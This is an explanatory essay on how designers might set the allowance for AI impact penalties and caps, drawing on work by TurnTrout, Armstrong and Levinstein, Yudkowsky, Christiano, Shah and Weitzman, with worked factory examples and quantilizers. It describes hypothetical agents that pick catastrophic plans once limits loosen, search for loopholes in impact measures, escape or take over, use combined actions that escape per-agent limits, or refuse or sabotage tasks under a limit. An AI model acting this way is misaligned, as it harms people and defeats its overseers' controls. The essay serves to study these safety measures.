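TurnTrout's statement of the theorem also has a gap. It assumes that at least one plan scores within the satisfactory range, but the calculation of Rₛ relies on a plan that scores at the top of that range. For example, the designers might believe that satisfactory plans score from 0.4 to 0.7, when the only satisfactory plan available scores 0.4 and has an impact of 4. The agent could also oil the machines, which would have an impact of 0.1 and score 0.39, just below the satisfactory range.

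The agent oils the machines until R = 65.4 and then switches to the catastrophe, although the formula still predicts a satisfactory plan by R = 13.3. The agent wouldn't prefer the satisfactory plan to oiling the machines until R = 390, because the satisfactory plan scores only 0.01 more. A cap of 4 would have worked. To use the theorem safely with an impact penalty, designers should set the top of the range at the score of a plan they know the agent can carry out.

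In their review, Naiff and Goel also raise the concern that the safe range may be unstable. The agent's switching points depend on which plans are open to it, and these can change after the designers have chosen R. Suppose the designers set R = 50 because, by the refined estimate, the agent won't choose a catastrophe before R = 60. If a fire then destroys the factory, the satisfactory plans disappear, and the catastrophe only has to beat doing nothing. It does so from R = 40, so the agent, with R = 50, chooses it. With the simple estimate, which compares the catastrophe only with doing nothing, the designers would have kept R below 40. Designers who expect conditions to change therefore have a reason to use the simple estimate, even though it gives a smaller buffer.

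Both estimates also depend on the figure of 40, and TurnTrout accepts that designers would have to argue for such figures informally. The theorem shows that they should argue about how much more impact a catastrophe has than a satisfactory plan. Without the theorem, they could only judge whether the penalty seemed severe enough.

### Where to start and how fast to loosen

If the designers trust all four numbers, they don't need to search. They can set R to 13.3, and the agent in the factory will choose B. TurnTrout emphasises the advantage of getting satisfactory work on the first try. Designers need to search when they have a good idea of the ratios but not of the absolute numbers. For example, they might be confident that any catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of useful work without knowing what number the measure will give to either.

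The buffer determines the largest safe step. Suppose the agent's work is unsatisfactory at the present allowance R. Then R must be below Rₛ. If the designers multiply R by k, the new allowance is below k × Rₛ. This is safe as long as k is no more than 1 + α, because

k × R < k × Rₛ ≤ (1 + α) × Rₛ ≤ R꜀

The designers can multiply the allowance by up to 4.5 at each step with the factory's refined estimate, and by 10 with a cap. If useful work needs an allowance a million times larger than the starting one, they reach it in ten runs by multiplying by 4.5 each time, and in twenty by doubling.

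The derivation assumes that the designers recognise satisfactory work, but they might miss it if the benefits take time to appear. Smaller steps leave room for this mistake. If the designers double R each time, the first satisfactory run happens at an allowance below 2 × Rₛ. If they overlook it and double R again, the allowance is still below 4 × Rₛ, within the guaranteed factor of 4.5. A second oversight could raise it to nearly 8 × Rₛ, beyond the guaranteed range.

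Missing a harmful result is a different mistake. Naiff and Goel warn that designers may not be able to tell when they have left the safe range, because the agent may know of long-term effects that they can't foresee. This is a serious weakness if the designers rely on inspecting each run for signs of danger. A buffer reduces that reliance. The designers still have to notice when the agent is useful, but they stop loosening the limit at that point, and the ratio of impacts keeps them away from the catastrophe.

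Knowing the buffer isn't enough to choose a starting allowance. TurnTrout illustrates this with a puzzle about a team that has proved a buffer of α = 1 and plans to start at R = 1. The plan may be disastrous, because the proof establishes the ratio of two allowances but not the value of either. If the impact measure scored every plan in the factory at a thousandth of its present impact, A would become the best plan at R = 0.0025 and the catastrophe at R = 0.12. The buffer would still be a factor of 48, but at R = 1 the agent would cause the catastrophe on its first run.

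TurnTrout suggests starting with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by that amount each time. This start is cautious because the agent can't choose a plan with more impact than making one paperclip. A plan that scores at most 1 can't beat doing nothing until R reaches the plan's impact, so the penalty set by R also caps impact at R.

If the designers raise R by a fixed amount each time, the first step is the largest in proportion. It doubles the allowance, which a buffer of α = 1 just covers. The next step multiplies it by 1.5, and later steps by less and less. However, an agent that needs a million paperclips' worth of impact would need about a million runs, compared with twenty if the designers doubled R each time.

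Experiments partly support loosening the limit in steps. *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, a summary of tests in small simulated worlds, reports that the results support this as a safe way to find a "just right" level of impact. But in such worlds the experimenters can see everything the agent has changed, and a catastrophe does no real harm. Designers can also automate the adjustment, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) does by recalibrating λ while the agent runs.

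### When the danger point is uncertain

The guarantees so far depend on knowing the minimum impact a catastrophe would have. If designers have only a rough idea of that minimum, every increase in the allowance adds some risk of catastrophe, which they have to weigh against the extra benefit.

Suppose the factory's designers use a cap and no longer know that the catastrophe has an impact of 40. They think there is a 0.1% chance that some catastrophe has an impact of 1 or less, a 0.3% chance that one has an impact of 2 or less, and a 2% chance that one has an impact of 4 or less. They assume that the agent would choose a catastrophe if the cap permitted it, and that the true benefit of A, B and C equals their scores. Let p be the chance of catastrophe, b the benefit if there is none, and L the loss if there is one. The expected value of a cap is then

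(1 − p) × b − p × L

The next table gives the results for losses of 10 (about fourteen times the benefit of C) and 100. The chances and losses are invented to illustrate the method.

| Cap | Best safe plan | Benefit | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value if the loss is 10 | Expected value if the loss is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | A | 0.4 | 0.1% | 0.39 | 0.300 |
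| 2 | B | 0.6 | 0.3% | 0.57 | 0.298 |
| 4 | C | 0.7 | 2% | 0.49 | −1.31 |

If the loss is 10, a cap of 2 is best. If the loss is 100, a cap of 1 is best, a cap of 2 is nearly as good (within 0.002), and a cap of 4 is worse than switching the agent off. Designers who can't decide between the two estimates could therefore reasonably choose a cap of 2.

The general rule is to raise the cap from R₁ to R₂ if

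(1 − p₂) × b₂ − (1 − p₁) × b₁ > (p₂ − p₁) × L

The left side is the extra benefit, allowing for the chance that a catastrophe prevents it, and the right side is the extra expected loss. Moving from no impact to a cap of 1 is worthwhile if the loss is below about 400, moving from 1 to 2 if it is below 99, and moving from 2 to 4 only if it is below 5.2.

The last figure is so low because, between 2 and 4, the risk grows faster and the benefit grows more slowly. If C had the same average return as B, 0.3 per unit of impact, its benefit would be 1.2. With the same risks, the designers should then accept a cap of 4 for any loss below 34. Diminishing returns reduce that threshold from 34 to 5.2.

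If benefit and risk change smoothly with the cap, the designers should stop where

(1 − p) × b′ = p′ × (b + L)

Here b′ is the extra benefit from one more unit of cap, and p′ is the extra chance of catastrophe. If b′ keeps falling while p′ stays level or rises, there is only one such point. If b′ rises, as it can for a project that is useful only once the agent finishes it, there may be several, and the designers have to compare their expected values.

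Designers who are uncertain about the size of the loss can use the average loss, because the expected value depends only on that. But a small chance of an enormous loss can account for most of the average. Suppose the designers think the loss is 10 with 99% probability and 10,000 with 1% probability. The average is about 110, so they should choose a cap of 1, whereas a cap of 2 would be better if they were certain the loss was 10.

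The best cap also depends on the number of runs and whether the danger point changes between them. If every run involves the same task under the same conditions, the danger point stays the same, so a cap that was safe on the first run will be safe on the hundredth. The designers then take the risk only once, while the benefit accumulates over a hundred runs. A loss of 1,000 would rule out any impact for a single run, but over a hundred runs it is equivalent to a loss of 10 per run, and the best cap is 2. If each run brings a new task with its own danger point, the designers take the risk every time, and a 0.3% chance of catastrophe per run becomes a 26% chance of at least one in a hundred runs.

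The weak part of this method is p, because designers can estimate the benefits by running the agent but can't measure how often a cap leads to catastrophe without risking one. If the true chances were ten times higher than in the table, a cap of 1 would already be best with a loss of 10.

### Fixing the impact or fixing the price

Economists have studied a similar choice for regulators who are unsure what a limit will cost. A regulator can limit a factory's pollution or charge the factory for each unit it emits. The two methods can achieve the same result if the regulator has complete information and if costs and benefits have the usual smooth curvature. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed that they differ when the regulator is uncertain. A quantity limit fixes the amount of pollution, whatever it costs the factory. A charge lets the amount vary with the factory's costs, which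 the factory knows better than the regulator.

Weitzman describes the regulated good as something desirable, such as clean air. For an impact limit, the equivalent good is an undisturbed world. The producer is the agent, the cost of leaving the world undisturbed is the score it gives up, and the benefit is the harm it avoids. The advantage of a price over a quantity is approximately

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

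where σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about marginal cost. C″ is how quickly marginal cost rises as the producer supplies more of the good, and B″ is how quickly marginal benefit changes, which is a negative number because marginal benefit falls. A price is better when Δ is positive, and a quantity is better when Δ is negative.

For an agent's impact, C″ is the rate at which marginal returns fall as impact increases, and −B″ is the rate at which marginal harm rises. A penalty per unit of impact is therefore better than a cap if marginal returns fall faster than marginal harm rises, as happens when returns diminish and marginal harm is constant. A cap is better if marginal harm rises faster.

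In a made-up example, the designers expect the marginal return to be 8 minus the impact, but it is equally likely to be 1 higher or 1 lower. They can cap impact at 4 or subtract 4 points from the agent's score per unit of impact. With the penalty, the agent's impact is 5 when returns are high and 3 when they are low. With the cap, it is 4 in both cases. The designers compare these impacts with the impact they would have wanted if they had known the returns in advance.

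| Marginal harm | Ideal impact | Impact under the price | Impact under the cap | Average loss under the price | Average loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises slowly (by 0.25 per unit of impact) | 3.2 or 4.8 | 3 or 5 | 4 | 0.025 | 0.4 |
| Rises steeply (by 3 per unit of impact) | 3.75 or 4.25 | 3 or 5 | 4 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

A penalty per unit of impact works well when harm rises slowly with impact, because the agent has more impact when it can achieve more by doing so. If harm rises steeply, the ideal impact hardly varies from case to case, but under the penalty the agent has far too much impact in some cases and far too little in others.

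In climate policy, harm rises slowly. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, apply a version of Weitzman's analysis to greenhouse gases and find that pricing emissions has several times the expected net benefits of limiting their quantity. The harm from many ordinary side effects of an AI agent may also rise slowly. If each broken vase does about as much harm as the last, a charge per vase is a sensible way to discourage breakages.

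A price also has an advantage when one setting has to cover many tasks. Weitzman finds that prices do relatively better as the number of independent producers grows, because low-cost producers respond more than high-cost ones. For a similar reason, one price could suit both the omelette and the vase shortcut, which no single cap could do.

Catastrophes are closer to Weitzman's examples of the opposite kind, such as the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. The benefit of one more unit of clean water changes abruptly near that point, so the regulator must avoid even a small error in the quantity. Harm rises in a similarly abrupt way when an agent's next plan is a catastrophe, which favours a cap.

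Weitzman also warns against setting prices when marginal costs are nearly constant over a range, because a tiny error in the price then causes a large change in quantity. The same thing happens in the factory at R = 120, where a slight increase in R takes the agent's impact from 4 to 40. Weitzman concludes that planners who are unsure of the curvatures will often prefer to set quantities, because doing so is better for avoiding very bad mistakes.

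Another reason to favour a cap applies especially to AI. Weitzman's basic model assumes that a producer's costs are real costs to society and are unrelated to the planner's uncertainty about the benefits. If costs and benefits rise together, the advantage shifts towards a quantity limit. A flawed goal can produce this pattern. An agent might discover that it could raise its score enormously by taking over a city's steel supply. The apparent cost of restraint would then be high, but so would the harm that restraint would prevent. Under a price on impact, the agent would have more impact to gain the higher score, just when its designers most want it to have less.

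The formula is of limited use for catastrophes because it is an approximation for small errors around a smooth optimum, and a disaster is large and abrupt. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the rule to several jurisdictions whose pollution affects one another, but the comparison of prices and quantities still depends on the slopes of marginal benefit and marginal cost. The case for a cap on catastrophic plans therefore rests more on the reasoning behind the formula than on a calculated value of Δ.

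Weitzman's comparison favours a cap against catastrophes and often a price for ordinary side effects, and designers can use both. He mentions a two-tiered price as one alternative to a single price or quantity. A price combined with a cap is an extreme version of this, in which the charge becomes prohibitive above a certain impact. In the factory, a price of R = 15 with a cap of 8 leads the agent to choose B. If an error in the goal gave the catastrophe a score of 20, the price alone would permit it, but with the cap the agent would still choose B.

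## Arguments that no allowance is both safe and useful

A buffer can exist only if some useful plan has much less impact than any catastrophe. In the paperclip factory, the useful plans have impacts of 1 to 4 and the catastrophe has an impact of 40. Several critics doubt that the real world has such a wide gap. If every worthwhile plan changed the world as much as a catastrophe does, any R high enough to allow one of those plans would also allow a catastrophe.

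### Success as a source of impact

There may be no allowance at which an AI achieves something without having too much impact. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this a more basic problem than the risk of loosening the limit too far in one step. When people can see that an AI has achieved something, they report it and comment on it, and the news might affect economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI. All of this counts as the AI's impact, because Armstrong and Levinstein measure impact against a world in which the AI was never turned on.

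Suppose that in the factory, news of any action the agent takes adds 50 to that action's impact. Plans A, B and C now have impacts of 51, 52 and 54, and the catastrophe has an impact of 90. Under a cap, useful work starts at R = 51 and the catastrophe at R = 90, so the factor between them falls from 40 to less than 1.8. Under a price, the agent switches from doing nothing to Plan C at R = 77 and to the catastrophe at R = 120, so the factor falls from 48 to less than 1.6. Designers using a price who started at R = 1 and kept doubling it would go from 64, where the agent does nothing, to 128, where it causes the catastrophe.

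The safe range disappears if the measure has a maximum that every action reaches. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains how this could happen. Every act has some tiny effect on everything in its future, so a measure that counts the things an act affects gives all acts the same maximum penalty, and the penalty no longer influences which one the agent chooses. In the factory, the agent would do nothing until R was large enough to allow any action, and would then choose the catastrophe because it has the highest score. Yudkowsky adds that the fault might stay hidden during training, because an AI with a crude model of the world may believe that its actions affect only a few things and discover later that they affect everything.

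Armstrong and Levinstein respond by exempting the effect the designers want. They reason that designers usually know quite well what benefit they are after.

Their simplest exemption covers the AI's output, such as a message. The designers install a second device that sends a random message if the AI is off, so that any message has some chance of appearing without the AI. They then compare the world in which the AI sent its message with a world in which the random device happened to send the same one. Whatever people do because of the message happens in both worlds, so it doesn't count as impact. Other effects do, such as the AI copying itself to another computer. This confines the danger to the message but doesn't make the message any safer. Plans for a better engine and plans for a self-replicating weapon would both have a measured impact of zero.

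A narrower exemption lets the AI make an announced success more likely. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random selector does so if the AI is off. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. The random selector would lead to this announcement one time in a thousand. The AI must keep its impact low given that the announcement is made, so the world after its advice succeeds must resemble the world after a lucky random pick. It could still make the announcement 500 times as likely by choosing the best stock half the time.

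This comparison covers only the worlds in which the owners make the announcement, so the owners need another limit for cases where the advice fails. It also works only when luck could plausibly have produced the success. Armstrong and Levinstein want the chance of success without the AI to be reasonably high, because the comparison world is then an ordinary one. A random string of letters that described a cure for cancer would be far stranger than a lucky stock pick, and it is little reassurance that the world with the AI resembles a world that strange. The exemption therefore suits an AI that does better at tasks people might have managed without it.

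### The asteroid

Designers sometimes want an AI to have a large effect. If an asteroid were heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it, a single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the Earth is a huge departure from the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein split the job between two AIs. Alice's goal is to output the correct x-coordinate for the laser, and Bob's is to output the correct y-coordinate. Each has its own start signal, which has a small chance of failing, and each AI's goal counts only worlds in which the other failed to start.

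If each signal fails one time in a thousand, independently of the other, there are four possibilities.

| Alice | Bob | Probability | Laser | Whose impact calculation includes this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 99.8% | Hits | Neither |
| On | Off | 0.1% | Misses | Alice's |
| Off | On | 0.1% | Misses | Bob's |
| Off | Off | 0.0001% | Misses | Both, as the baseline |

Alice compares the world in which only she is on with the world in which she and Bob are both off. The laser misses in both worlds, so she can output the correct coordinate with almost no impact and get her full score. Bob does the same. But they are very likely both on, so the laser receives two correct coordinates and deflects the asteroid.

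The limit still restrains each AI separately. Alice cannot escape and take over the world, because that would be a large change even with Bob off. But neither AI's calculation includes the case where both are on, which happens 99.8% of the time. Both calculations therefore leave out any harm that arises only from combining the two outputs, just as they leave out the deflection. The designers have to know for themselves that the combination is safe. They can check this for a pair of coordinates, but it would be much harder for two halves of a recipe for an unfamiliar drug.

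The method also fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other. Each would have to act as though the other were off while seeing that it is on, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined. They considered having each AI derive a general concept of low impact from the worlds in which the other is off, then apply it in all worlds. But "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" also counts as low impact in the worlds where the other is off, and they found no easy way to exclude concepts like this.

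### Tasks that need large effects

Many ambitious tasks can't be split into two harmless halves as the asteroid task can. Yudkowsky considers an AI whose task is to reduce the chance that some other AI will turn the Earth, and eventually other galaxies, into paperclips. Success would change the strategic situation for everyone, and its impact would be vast by any measure that extends far enough into the future. An agent with an impact limit might refuse the task, carry it out in the way least likely to work, or afterwards restore the danger to its original level. Similarly, an agent that cured cancer might kill enough people to keep the world's death rate where it was.

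Exempting everything that follows from completing the task would allow too much. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI has to paint all cars pink. The owners want people to notice the new colour, so they exempt the consequences of the cars being pink. But if the AI paints the cars with self-replicating pink nanomachines, the spread of the nanomachines is also a consequence, so it would be exempt too. The owners could exempt only typical consequences, since almost any way of painting a car lets people see the colour and very few ways produce paint that spreads. Yudkowsky doubts that this is enough, because if the task is to shut down a nuclear plant, the owners want the AI to lean towards preventing a release of radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown would release some.

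Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questions whether the amount of impact is the right thing to limit. He wants AI systems to help people negotiate agreements, improve institutions and build safer AI in a world that is changing quickly. He most fears a gradual failure in which people depend on AI to manage a world they understand less and less, until they can no longer steer it, and nobody feels able to stop because others might continue. Christiano asks in what sense that outcome has more impact than the help people wanted. He thinks low impact would be valuable if everyone had agreed not to transform the world with AI and feared doing so by accident, but he considers that unlikely.

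If Christiano is right, the factory example ranks plans by impact in the wrong order for the most important tasks. A useful plan might have an impact of 100 and a score of 0.9, while the catastrophe has an impact of 40 and a score of 1. Because the catastrophe has a higher score and less impact, the agent will not choose the useful plan under any cap or penalty on impact. All of the benefit is then lost to the limit, and loosening the limit recovers none of it.

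Alex Turner replies to Christiano that limited agents could slow such a world down. If each agent can change events only slightly, people are less likely to be surprised by a sudden gain in any one agent's power. He also suggests that an impact limit might make it safe to build oracles (AI systems that only answer questions), which could help researchers with the remaining alignment problems. Turner concedes that using an oracle's answers this way would not, on a simple reading, be low impact. His proposal therefore depends on something like the exempted output, so the risk lies in the answers.

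In *Reframing Impact* (2019), a later series of essays, Turner claims that an impact measure might stop a powerful agent from ruining things "without assuming anything about the objective". This claim is more about preventing disaster than about how much the agent can accomplish. In *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* (2019), Matthew Barnett lists a related use, in which researchers limit an AI's impact while they test whether it can do something extremely dangerous. Such a test is useful if the researchers learn something from it, even if the AI accomplishes very little.

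Other critics worry that limited agents would be unsuitable for small tasks. In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* (2019), a discussion that Turner started, one contributor notes that AUP aims only to prevent catastrophic side effects. An AI whose safety depended on AUP alone could still cause lesser harms, so it would be a poor choice for inventing a better widget. The contributor thinks people should use such an AI only to reduce risks to humanity's survival, where lesser harms might be worth accepting. But Yudkowsky and Christiano expect those tasks to need the largest effects.

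Whether any allowance is both safe and useful therefore depends on the task. Retuning a machine is useful and has little impact, so these arguments do not defeat the case for limiting an agent that does factory work. They are much stronger against the hope that a single low-impact agent will remove the danger from all other agents.

For larger tasks, Yudkowsky suggests that the agent could use the measure to rank the effects of its plan by size and ask its operators about every large one. They might allow a cancer cure to raise the population but forbid it to spread on its own. The allowance would then set how large an effect can be before the agent has to ask permission. A small allowance would take more of the operators' time, but it would not rule out the task.

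### Shah's three-way conflict

Yudkowsky's examples and Christiano's doubt involve changes that are similar in size but very different in value. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, turns this into a general objection. In a March 2019 newsletter, quoted in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, he says it is hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful things. He expects a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two, and complains that researchers working on impact measures have said little about it.

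An impact measure can easily prevent catastrophe and be independent of human values if the agent doesn't have to be useful. Shah's example is a measure that assigns an impact of 2 to everything except doing nothing. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and R = 1, the agent will never act, so it causes no catastrophe but is worthless. A measure that assigns zero to every plan is also independent of human values and leaves the agent as useful as it can be, but it doesn't prevent any catastrophes.

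It is hard to satisfy all three because the same physical change can be trivial or terrible depending on what people care about. Victoria Krakovna, first author of the relative reachability paper, discusses an example by Armstrong on the podcast AXRP (2021). A robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the water was ordinary, nobody minds, but if it was special, the loss might matter a lot. Her interviewer, Daniel Filan, compares a butterfly that changes the weather across the world a year later with someone who deliberately steers a hurricane into a major city. Both change the weather a great deal, and it is hard to distinguish them without mentioning that people care about the city.

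Shah's own example was a Go program that beat the world's best players. If people had valued human superiority at board games above almost everything, the program would have been a catastrophe, and a measure with no information about values could not have detected this. Turner answered that such a program leaves people able to switch it off and carry on with their other goals. He argued that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different things, and that a measure can detect this without information about which of them people value. He challenged critics to describe a terrible outcome with low objective impact.

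One candidate is suffering inside a computer simulation, which might leave everyone else's abilities intact. Turner accepts that AUP does nothing to prevent an agent from causing suffering within its own reasoning, though he regards this as a separate problem. Shah argues that the lack of other examples proves little, because a clever agent will search through far more plans than its critics can. Proposed measures also have loopholes, which are large changes that they count as small or don't count at all, and an agent that wants a higher score has a reason to look for them. Shah does not claim to have proved that the three conditions conflict. Turner warns against treating a failure to see a solution as evidence that there is none, and he has a point about whether one is logically possible, but designers who have to choose an allowance need a measure that works.

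Krakovna agrees with Shah that a useful measure is probably impossible without information about values, but she doesn't think independence from values matters much. Designers can put human preferences into the way the measure describes the world, or give more weight to some of the options it tries to preserve. An answer in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* suggests that a more relevant test is whether designing the measure is easier than teaching the AI everything people value. It mentions RLSP, a method that infers preferences from the state of the world when the AI starts. For instance, an unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that people have taken care to walk round it.

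Naiff and Goel give several further reasons why measuring impact might be easier. The measure has to be accurate only for low-impact actions, as long as it places all others outside the permitted region. It can also rely on rough indicators. The disappearance of the Moon would be a reliable sign of high impact even to someone who doesn't care about the Moon, because so much else would change with it. And overestimating an action's impact loses some benefit but causes no harm.

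That last kind of error can rule out a lot of useful work. Naiff and Goel suggest that when people disagree about an action's impact, the agent could use the highest of their ratings. Suppose 99 residents rate the repainting of a shop at 1 and one resident rates it at 12. The average is 1.11, well within a cap of 4, but the agent uses the 12 and leaves the shop alone. As more people contribute ratings, the highest can only rise or stay the same, so a cap that permitted useful work in a village might permit nothing in a city. A measure that counts irrelevant changes, such as the movement of air molecules, can rule out useful work in a similar way. Like the publicity in the factory example, these changes add impact to both useful and catastrophic plans and bring the two closer together.

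Once the measure contains some information about values, the designers can also let the limit depend on an action's value. Naiff and Goel propose that an agent should refuse actions with high impact and low or very uncertain value. Their example is restraining a person whom the AI suspects of planning a crime, which has a high impact but a debatable, perhaps slightly positive, benefit.

They give no formula, but one simple version subtracts a margin for uncertainty from the estimated value before comparing it with the penalty for impact. Suppose R = 4 and restraining the suspect has an impact of 8, so the penalty is 2. If the AI estimates the value at 2.5, it acts when no margin is subtracted. If that estimate could easily be wrong by 3, subtracting 3 leaves −0.5, and the AI refuses. If putting out a fire has the same impact, an estimated value of 4 and an uncertainty of 0.5, the AI still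 acts, because 3.5 exceeds the penalty of 2.

This would reduce the benefit lost to a limit, because the AI could still take large actions that are clearly worthwhile. But it protects less against a wrong goal, because the AI estimates the value itself. In the factory example, the agent gives the catastrophe a score of 1.0 with no uncertainty. Naiff and Goel's suggestion that the agent stay on the efficient frontier has the same weakness. The catastrophe is on the frontier because no other plan scores as high, so a separate cap is still necessary.

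### Small impacts that add up

Even if one agent has a good allowance, its users may run many copies, and diminishing returns give them a strong reason to do so. Suppose a company owns several identical factories, each with its own agent and the same set of plans, and wants to keep total impact at 4.

| Number of agents | Cap for each | Plan each agent chooses | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | C | 0.7 |
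| 2 | 2 | B | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1 | A | 1.6 |
| 8 | 0.5 | Nothing | 0 |

For the same total impact, four agents with small allowances achieve more than twice as much as one agent with a large allowance. The first unit of impact in each factory brings the most benefit, so spreading the total across more factories increases the benefit until the allowances are too small for any useful plan.

But if the limit applies only to each agent separately, the total can exceed 4. Forty agents, each capped at 1, would have a total score of 16 and a total impact of 40, the same impact as the catastrophe. Forty retuned machines in forty towns might do no more than forty times the harm of one, which their owners may happily accept. The danger is greater when the agents all draw on a shared resource, such as a river or a power grid.

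Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that several low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. One reason is that each AI compares the world with what would happen if it alone did nothing. Yudkowsky describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over if the other fails. Each calculates that the task would be done without it, so it puts its own impact close to zero, however much the two change the world together. Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to the existence of the others. Each would then judge its impact as if it were the only one, so it would count the full impact of the task.

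They call this a patch for one particular problem, and it does not cover every kind of accumulation. Suppose fifty agents each run a factory that releases one unit of waste into a river, where the fish die if the total reaches 40. If one factory stopped, the remaining 49 units would still kill the fish, so each agent finds that it has no effect on them. An agent that ignores the other factories also finds no effect, because one unit alone kills no fish. The asteroid plan relies on the same failure to count combined effects, since its two AIs ignore each other and together do something neither would do alone.

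Turner hopes for a measure under which the combined impact of several agents never exceeds the sum of their allowances. A measure that compares each agent's action with its own inaction doesn't guarantee this. In the river example, the agents' separate effects on the fish add up to zero, but together the agents leave the river dead. The designers need to compare the world with one in which none of the agents acts.

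Repeated actions by one agent can accumulate in the same way, depending on how quickly the world recovers. If an agent adds 1 unit of impact a day and 10% of the accumulated change fades each day, the total levels off at 10. If only 2% fades, the total approaches 50 and passes 40 after about eighty days, although the agent still adds only 1 unit a day. A daily cap of 1 unit would allow both cases, but a cap on the accumulated change could allow the first and prevent the second.

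A limit on the total can also lose less benefit than equal limits on each agent. If four factories have a total of 6 to share, equal caps of 1.5 lead every agent to choose Plan A, for a score of 1.6. A shared limit of 6 lets two agents choose A and two choose B, for a score of 2.0. A shared limit requires someone to see what all the agents plan to do and decide which of them may do more. A company can arrange this for its own factories, but if the fifty factories on the river belong to fifty companies, each could keep its agent within a sensible allowance and their combined impact would still kill the fish.

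## Benefit and risk when the limit is on departure from ordinary behaviour

Every limit discussed so far relies on a measure of how much the agent changes the world. Designers can instead limit how far the agent's behaviour departs from a trusted reference, such as how a careful person would do the same job, which doesn't require that measure.

A limit on departure from ordinary behaviour restricts how unusual an agent's actions are, not how much they change the world. Opening the floodgates may be routine for a dam operator, although it transforms the valley below, while writing the day's log in verse would be very unusual and change almost nothing. Designers therefore can't use results about this kind of limit to decide how much impact to allow. The results are still informative because the trade-off has the same form: one number sets the agent's freedom, the score rises as that number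 grows, and the danger comes from the gap between the score and the true benefit. Researchers who train language models have also measured what happens past the point where more freedom does harm, which nobody could responsibly do with an agent capable of causing a catastrophe.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit of this kind called the quantilizer. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), describes an agent that starts from a reference distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by likelihood. The agent ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it samples from the whole reference distribution, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action possible under that distribution.

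The limit on harm follows from a short argument, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out in full. Let D(a) be the probability that the reference takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under the reference, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make them sum to 1. It never takes the other actions. For every action, then,

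Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and harm is never negative, multiplying by c(a) and adding up gives

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the reference. Designers need to know only that the reference seldom takes harmful actions, not which actions those are.

Suppose the reference is a manager of the paperclip factory who does nothing 50% of the time, chooses Plan A 40% of the time, Plan B 9% and Plan C just under 1%, and causes the catastrophe one time in a million.

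| q | Average score | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.70 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | certain |

The risk rises as fast as the bound allows, because the catastrophe has the highest score and so is always in the top fraction. The first tenfold increase in risk nearly triples the score, the second adds 15%, and the third adds almost nothing.

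No other rule scores higher than a quantilizer under the same limit. If no action may be more than t times as likely as in the reference, the agent scores highest by giving the top-ranked actions t times their reference probability until the total reaches 1. A quantilizer with q = 1/t does this. *When to use quantilization* concludes that varying q gives the best available trade-offs between score and the guaranteed upper limit on harm.

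### How fast the score rises with the harm bound

The score a designer gives up by choosing a larger q depends on the distribution of the reference's scores. If it is normal, the top fraction q averages φ(z)/q standard deviations above the mean, where φ is the standard normal density and a fraction q of scores lie more than z standard deviations above the mean. For q = 0.1, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.1755, so the top tenth averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean.

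A Pareto distribution has a much heavier tail, so extreme values are far more common. With an index of 2 and a minimum of 1, the chance of a score above x is 1/x², so the top fraction q of scores starts at 1/√q. The average score above any threshold is twice the threshold, so the quantilizer averages 2/√q.

| q | Harm bound, as a multiple of the reference's harm | Average score, normal (standard deviations above the mean) | Average score, Pareto |
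|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.76 | 6.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.67 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 3.37 | 63 |

Returns diminish in both columns, but much faster in the normal case than in the Pareto case. In the normal case, lowering q from 0.01 to 0.001 adds about a thirteenth as much score per unit increase in the harm bound as the previous step did. In the Pareto case, it adds about a third as much.

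The limit a cautious designer should choose therefore depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the reference behaviour does average harm worth 0.01 units of score, and the designer plans for the worst harm the bound allows. The designer then subtracts 0.1 at q = 0.1, 1 at q = 0.01 and 10 at q = 0.001. With normal scores, the net result is about 1.7 at both q = 0.1 and q = 0.01, and −6.6 at q = 0.001. With Pareto scores, it is 6.2, 19 and 53, so the loosest limit is best. In fields where a few actions are worth vastly more than the rest, a tight limit gives up a lot of benefit, provided that the extreme scores are accurate.

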